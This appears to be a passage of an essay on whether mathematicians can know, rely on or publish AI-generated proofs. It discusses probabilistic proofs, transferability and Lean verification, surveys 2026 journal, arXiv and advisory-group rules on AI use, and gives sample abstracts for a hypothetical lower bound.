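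Mathematicians' behaviour in 2026 mostly fits Duede and Davey's conclusion. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release, before anyone could have read it. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) accepts that research depends on verifiability, but agrees with Thurston that mathematics ultimately depends on creating and communicating understanding. Someone who accepts this can still say that people know theorems they do not understand. Cook describes the four-colour theorem this way. Everyone is satisfied that it is true, particularly since its formalization in the proof assistant Coq in 2005, but no proof lets a reader see why four colours are enough.

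### Could enough reviews replace a proof?

Duede and Davey's argument does not help with an informal proof that only AI models have reviewed, because the reviewers are as opaque as the author. Their verdicts are inductive evidence. Could inductive evidence be strong enough that it should count as proof?

Don Fallis argues that sometimes it could. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), he looks for a goal that would explain why mathematicians accept only deductive proofs as a way to establish mathematical claims. One of his examples is the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. To test an odd number N, one writes N − 1 as 2ˢ·m with m odd, and picks a random whole number a from 1 to N − 1. One then starts with aᵐ and squares repeatedly to get s numbers in all, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. If N is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is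 N − 1, so if neither happens, N is certainly not prime.

For N = 9, m is 1 and s is 3. Starting with a = 2 gives the remainders 2, 4 and 7, which prove that 9 is not prime. Of the eight possible choices of a, only 1 and 8 fail to reveal this. Michael Rabin proved that for every odd number that is not prime, at least three-quarters of the choices reveal it. The probability that such a number passes k independent tests is therefore at most 1/4ᵏ, which is less than one in a billion for k = 15.

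An undetected error in the 10,000-page classification of finite simple groups is far more likely than a wrong result from the prime test. Mathematicians also accept proofs with gaps. Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem with only a sketch of a proof, and a full proof did not appear for decades. So a lack of certainty or completeness doesn't explain why mathematicians reject the prime test. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list, Fallis was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics* ought to publish results confirmed in this way.

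Even if Fallis is right, repeated AI reviews are much weaker evidence than repeated prime tests. Rabin's theorem limits the chance that a test passes a number that is not prime, and random choices make the tests independent. No theorem limits how often an AI reviewer accepts a wrong proof, and reviewers that tend to miss the same errors are not independent.

Yacin Hamami argues in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* that probabilistic evidence alone, however strong, is not enough for knowledge. If you hold one of a million lottery tickets, you have an excellent reason to believe that it will lose, but most philosophers deny that you know it. Hamami argues that anyone who claims to know a theorem from a probabilistic proof alone would also have to claim to know that the ticket will lose. Easwaran notes, though, that you would have the same evidence about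 the lottery if your ticket were the winner, whereas a number that is not prime would almost certainly fail a probabilistic test for primality.

### Whether a Lean file is transferable

Easwaran concedes all of Fallis's points about certainty and gaps, but argues that mathematicians reject the prime test because it does not produce transferable proofs. A proof is transferable if considering its steps is enough to convince an expert of its conclusion, without trusting whoever produced it. Ordinary proofs are transferable, including long ones and ones with gaps that an expert can fill.

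The prime test requires the reader to trust its author. She can publish the numbers she tried, but they are convincing only if she chose them at random, which the reader cannot check. Someone who wanted to pass 9 off as a prime could publish only the tests for 1 and 8, both of which 9 passes. A large number that is not prime may have a hundred such choices. Agreeing on a fixed list in advance does not always help, because an author with some freedom over which number to test could look for a non-prime that passes.

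Easwaran acknowledges that transferability matters mainly to communities, since a mathematician working alone would have no use for it. It keeps all the evidence public, so nobody needs special authority and later readers with higher standards can find old mistakes.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, rejects the distinction because a sceptical reader can choose her own random numbers and run the prime test again. Easwaran had considered this and argued that the reader would then have a new series of steps, so the author's argument had not been transferred. Fallis, replying in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, accepts that the community's goals matter but denies that transferability explains the complete rejection of probabilistic proofs. Scientists publish experiments that others can repeat, and Easwaran leaves open whether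 mathematicians should do something similar.

Suppose an expert can rerun the mathematician's Lean file but cannot follow it. The file contains every step, and she can inspect any of them. She doesn't need to know how the author obtained it, because if the kernel is sound, a thousand failed attempts by a model don't make the proof Lean finally accepts misleading. Readers of a prime test do need to know how the author chose the numbers, since trying a thousand lists and publishing the only one that worked would mislead them.

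However, the expert who reruns the file does not consider the steps herself. Easwaran thinks that computer proofs are transferable in principle but calls them borderline for this reason. His definition combines two things that usually go together, not having to trust the author and being convinced by the steps. With a Lean file, the expert has the first without the second. She has to trust a checker, but she can choose it or write it herself, so she doesn't depend on any particular person's word. That seems to be enough for the public checking that Easwaran values. It is less clearly enough if the proof uses `native_decide`, because the proof then doesn't contain the steps of the calculation for anyone to inspect.

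### Three versions of the removed logarithm

We can compare three things the model might give the mathematician. It might only assert that the bound is d². It might supply the informal 90-page proof, which several other models then review and accept. Or it might supply a formal proof that passes several checkers and whose statement she has audited. Most of these philosophers wrote before language models existed, so the table applies their arguments to her case and does not report their own verdicts.

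| View | The model's word alone | Informal proof reviewed by other models | Formal proof with an audited statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical argument | Evidence at best | Evidence at best | Good evidence |
| Tymoczko | Evidence at best, as with Simon | Evidence at best, while the reviewers' reliability is unknown | Knowledge, partly empirical |
| Hardwig | Not knowledge without good reason to trust the model | Not knowledge unless experts vouch for the parts | Knowledge, if a chain of trust can end with a checker |
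| Burge | Known error rates defeat any entitlement to believe it | Known error rates probably defeat it here too | A priori knowledge |
| Duede and Davey | Inductive evidence | Inductive evidence | A priori knowledge, if the checker is transparent |
| Fallis | Too weak | Too weak, because the reviewers may share errors | Strong enough |
| Easwaran | Nothing to transfer | The proof may be transferable, but the reviews are not | Transferable, or a borderline case |

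None of these views treats a claim by one or more models as knowledge. All except the sceptical argument allow the mathematician to know the formal theorem, though some attach conditions. A sceptic who denies that the mathematician can know it would also have to deny that anyone knows the classification of finite simple groups.

The answer is most likely to change for the informal proof. If the mathematician and her colleagues worked through all 90 pages and found them correct, even the sceptic would agree that those who had grasped the whole proof knew the theorem. If tests showed that AI reviewers very rarely accept wrong proofs of this kind, then by Tymoczko's argument people might know the theorem empirically without anyone having read the proof, though Duede and Davey would still call this inductive evidence.

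For the formal proof, the audit may be the weakest part. On most of these views she can know the formal theorem, but if she has some doubt that it matches her abstract, she should hesitate to claim she knows the published theorem.

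## What the author may claim, and who answers for mistakes

The mathematician has to decide what to do with the bound of order d², whether or not she knows that it holds. Suppose she gives a seminar on the bound and can't answer when someone asks how the proof removes the logarithm. How much this matters depends on whether she has only said that she believes the bound, has used it in other work, or has published it as a theorem under her own name.

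### Believing, relying and publishing

Believing the bound commits the author to very little. She can be 70 per cent confident and later change her mind, and if she is wrong, she has mostly misled herself. An informal proof and a few favourable reviews might be enough reason for her to stop looking for an algorithm that beats d² and work on something else for the year.

Relying on the bound in further work is riskier because errors accumulate. If a paper uses five results, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is about 77 per cent. She can protect her readers by stating the bound as an assumption, so that her new theorem begins "if every deterministic algorithm needs at least a constant times d² queries" and still holds even if the bound turns out to be false.

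She can do this without understanding the proof if she needs only the statement. Kerger's extension to yes-or-no variables also needed a fact that his theorem's statement leaves out. To extend the new bound in the same way, she would have to find the corresponding fact in the 90 pages or get the model to prove it as a separate theorem.

If the mathematician publishes the bound as proved, she takes the credit and invites other people to rely on it without checking, and they will expect something in return. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), describes the traditional norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for the content. Those who make significant advances also usually give talks and answer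 colleagues' questions. With an audited Lean proof, she could reasonably say that she has verified the result, but she does not understand the argument, which leaves open whether she can take responsibility for it.

### The argument about responsibility

One might argue that an author can't take responsibility for a proof she doesn't understand. She can accept blame if it is wrong, but she also has to answer objections, repair gaps and tell people which later results an error affects, and these require her to be able to explain the proof. If a reader reports a gap in the ninth case of the recursion, she can only pass the question to the model, and she has no good way to judge the reply.

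The mathematician can still be responsible for choosing the checks and carrying them out properly. None of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example could have explained their whole experiment, but we don't conclude that nobody was responsible for the paper. She decides which definitions to use, which checkers to run and whether to mention the model's failed attempts. If the constant in her formal theorem depends on d and she missed this because she never read the definitions, that is her fault.

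Suppose instead that her proof turns out to have exploited a kernel bug that several checkers shared. She is hardly to blame, but she still has to withdraw the theorem and warn the people who used it. She can do that without understanding the recursion, just as OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts over a sign error whether or not anyone there fully understood them.

This reply is convincing for a formal proof with an audited statement, because the checks are strong enough to support the theorem. It is much less convincing for an informal proof, which might still be more likely wrong than right even if she organized ten AI reviews impeccably and published every report. If she conducts the reviews carefully, she may say what the reviewers concluded, but not yet that the theorem is proved.

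Even with a perfect formal check, she may fail to credit earlier work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) holds human authors responsible for citing relevant earlier work as well as for correctness. The quantity that takes two pages to define might be a standard tool in another field, under another name. Lean would still accept the proof, and an author who doesn't understand the quantity is unlikely to recognize it. She would need a thorough literature search, and preferably a specialist who can say where the idea came from.

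### A proposal to require formal proof

On a forum for Lean users in November 2025, Kevin Buzzard posted a slide from a talk by the mathematician Emily Riehl. Riehl had proposed that artificially generated mathematical text should not count as proof until a proof assistant has certified it. She wanted to defend the literature against "vibe proving", in which someone prompts a model for a proof. *Discussion* (Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, 2025) is the thread that followed.

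Timothy Chow objected to Riehl's policy because mathematicians have published computer-assisted proofs for decades. Doron Zeilberger's "co-author" Shalosh B. Ekhad, for example, is his computer, which often generates mathematical text. Chow asked whether such papers would stop being proofs until someone formalized them. He had also served on the committee that considered a proof of the q-TSPP conjecture, which is about counting highly symmetric stacks of cubes, for the Robbins Prize. The proof relied on a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program whose source code users can't see. When Chow tried to run everything, he had to email one of the authors for a crucial missing component. The committee had reservations but gave the paper the prize. Chow asked whether Riehl's policy would have required the committee to declare that the paper contained no real proof, since people and a machine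 had each produced only part of the argument. In his view, an argument's origin doesn't matter once someone has vetted it properly.

Riehl answered that she meant to set a higher standard for machine text, because people who write proofs usually have more evidence than they put on paper. They can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. This reason applies fully to the mathematician's 90 pages, because if there is a gap in them, nobody knows the missing argument.

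Chow also warned that most people will lie about using a language model if admitting it "sentences me to months of hard labor" with a proof assistant. Jason Rute had already met a mathematics PhD who got a key idea for his thesis problem from a language model and didn't want to admit it. Still, Chow came to think a double standard might be useful, because mathematicians who dislike machine-written proofs might start to see the value of proof assistants.

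AI has since made formalization much quicker in some cases, which reduces but doesn't remove the temptation to lie. Chow's objection to sorting proofs by origin still seems right. A better rule might require a formal proof whenever no author can explain the argument, regardless of who or what produced it. Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger could presumably explain what their program computed for the q-TSPP proof. Rute asked about authors who understand a proof that an AI system found. Under this rule they could publish it in the ordinary way, as Kerger did with his better bound. The mathematician would have to formalize her proof because she can't explain it.

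She might not have to formalize the whole argument. In the same thread, Terence Tao expected to see papers that formalize only one intricate part of an argument and treat the lemmas it needs from the literature as axioms. For her, that part would be the recursion, where a growing constant could go unnoticed. Someone would then have to check the assumed lemmas and how the formal part fits into the rest.

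A Lean proof does not help if its author can't judge the statement. Eric Vergo, a self-described well-intentioned amateur, spent about a week getting Anthropic's Claude Code to write more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials. He was deliberately as careless as possible. All the code compiled, but he said he was not qualified to tell whether it legitimately proved what he had in mind. He could not audit the code, so he could not take responsibility for the checks either.

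Kim Morrison responded by suggesting that AI-written projects should not count unless one short file states the main theorem using only Mathlib. This rule would help with Vergo's project, because Mathlib probably already has the definitions it needs. The mathematician's project would not meet the rule for now, because Mathlib has no definition of her oracle or her class of algorithms. Morrison would expect a person to submit such definitions to Mathlib first, which would also get other people to review them.

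### Current rules and guidelines

Most mathematicians post their papers on the preprint server arXiv before a journal accepts them. Under arXiv's code of conduct, each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, however the authors generated it, according to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's computer science section (ETV Bharat, 2026). Since May 2026, authors have faced a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, such as invented references or leftover instructions to a chatbot. A section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv.

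Research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The ban also targets carelessness that a moderator can see, which does not include an error such as a supposed constant that grows inside an eleven-case recursion.

Moderators have little time to look for one. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the server received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October the server introduced a new stopgap limit on how often authors can submit. Authors may still use AI as a research tool.

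The London Mathematical Society's journals require more detail. Under the society's *Artificial Intelligence* policy, updated in November 2025, authors must declare any use of AI, including for generating ideas and for constructing or verifying proofs. They must name the tool and describe what it did. An AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot be accountable for the work, and the named authors take full responsibility. The editor and the society have the final say on whether a particular use was appropriate.

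The society also treats it as misconduct for a referee to upload a manuscript to an AI tool. Even if the mathematician had ten models review her 90 pages before she submitted them, her referee would have to read them without AI. A Lean file would help, since the referee could run a proof checker on it without giving the manuscript to an AI tool.

The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, contains recommendations for the whole profession. Alper and colleagues want papers to include a section disclosing the tools used. They suggest that professional organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission. The mathematician could arrange formal verification or outside review, but she could not write the description herself or tell whether one written by the model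 was accurate.

The advisory group AGMAI deals most directly with proofs that nobody understands. Its nine members are mathematicians and physicists, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of the members about an advisory board. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that restricts their public statements.

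Under AGMAI's recommendations of 29 September, a mathematician who fully understands a paper and is responsible for it should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. If the people who prompted the model don't understand its proof, the AI company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The company should also disclose how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. It should have the proof formalized as far as possible, with a challenge file for comparator, and state clearly what remains unformalized. It should also help pay for the work of understanding the proof, so AGMAI does not consider a formal proof sufficient on its own.

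The second set of recommendations fits the mathematician's situation better than the first, even though it is meant for companies, and she could follow most of it with little effort.

OpenAI consulted the group before publishing its 722 manuscripts in October. According to International Business Times, the company released estimates of the computing resources used and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but did not name the model, and the group has not endorsed the results. Peter Woit complains in *Slopocalypse* that the group then left the mathematical community to judge how far OpenAI had followed the group's advice. The group had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and OpenAI had used such a model.

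### Objections that a correct proof does not answer

Some mathematicians object to the whole practice. AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) announced an association whose members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. AHM's *Members* adds an optional promise not to use AI models in research, which 532 of 808 members had made by early October. Membership later passed 1,000, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*.

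AHM argues that mathematical progress requires expertise, which people develop by writing and thinking carefully, so automated production undermines the field even if the theorems are true. It also objects to companies using mathematics to advertise their products, and fears for students, journals and the environment. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that when OpenAI released its manuscripts, AHM called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

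Checking the proof in Lean would not resolve these objections, because they apply even if the proof is correct. A member who has not made the optional promise could still use a model to look for a proof, provided she wrote the paper herself. In practice, that requirement would rule out publishing the 90-page proof, since nobody can put an argument they don't understand into their own words.

In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Etingof (2026) advises young mathematicians to make the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics". By that standard, the mathematician has gained a theorem and should keep trying to understand why it is true.

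### Four abstracts for one bound

The wording of her abstract should depend on how far the checking has gone. The model, the colleague and all version numbers in the examples below are invented.

If nobody has checked the proof:

> Kerger proved that deterministic algorithms using only function values need at least order d²/log(d+1) queries to minimize convex functions to accuracy of order d^(−1/2). Model M (release 2.1) wrote the attached 90-page argument (version 1), which, if correct, would remove the logarithm from this bound. Nobody, including me, has checked the argument, and I do not claim that the improved bound holds.

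Even if the bound is false, she hasn't made a false claim. But she should probably send this to a few specialists rather than post it on a preprint server, because under the rules described above, her admission that she hasn't checked the model's output could be the incontrovertible evidence that leads to a ban.

After some informal checking:

> Model M (release 2.1) has produced an argument that these algorithms need at least order d² queries. In version 2 of the manuscript, I checked the 31 inequalities in Appendix B and computed the constant in the main recursion for m up to 1,024. The constant stayed below 3 over that range. Two other models each reviewed version 1 three times, and I attach all six reports. No person has checked the whole recursion, and I cannot explain how it removes the logarithm. I offer the bound as a conjecture.

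This shows readers that the AI reviews do not cover the changes between versions 1 and 2, and that she has published all six reports, not only the favourable ones. She is responsible for the 31 inequalities and for describing the other checks accurately.

Once Lean has accepted a proof, but before the audit:

> Lean 4.40 has accepted a proof of `lower_bound`, a formal theorem that Model M (release 2.1) wrote to express a lower bound of order d². I ran commit 7c1e of the repository through comparator, with the official kernel and nanoda 0.5. The proof uses only the three standard axioms. The model also wrote the definitions and the challenge file, and I have not yet confirmed that they match the bound described here.

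Shortening this to "we give a formally verified lower bound of order d²" would be wrong, because a theorem covering only continuous query rules could have passed the same checks. The author has little reason to publish before doing the audit.

After the audit:

> A formal proof in Lean shows that, for some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large d, every deterministic algorithm that uses only exact function values needs at least cd² queries to minimize every convex 1-Lipschitz function on the d-dimensional unit ball to accuracy 10⁻⁷/√d. Model M (release 2.1) found the proof. I wrote the definitions and the challenge file before the model began formalizing the proof. B. Lee, who had not seen this paper, restated the theorem correctly from the code. Comparator accepted commit 9d40 with the official kernel of Lean 4.40 and with nanoda 0.5. No person has fully checked the model's informal account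 (version 3), and I cannot explain how the argument removes the logarithm.

Here she can state the bound as a theorem. If the definitions turn out to be wrong, she and Lee made the mistake. The 90-page informal account needs its own warning, because Lean checked only the formal proof and the account may differ from it.

She also avoids the phrase "we show". Riehl pointed out in the Lean thread that writers use it to acknowledge a collaboration with readers. But the mathematician can't yet guide anyone through the recursion. At the seminar she could present the definitions, explain how she and Lee checked them, and take questions about what the theorem covers, though when someone asks where the logarithm went, she will have to say she doesn't know.
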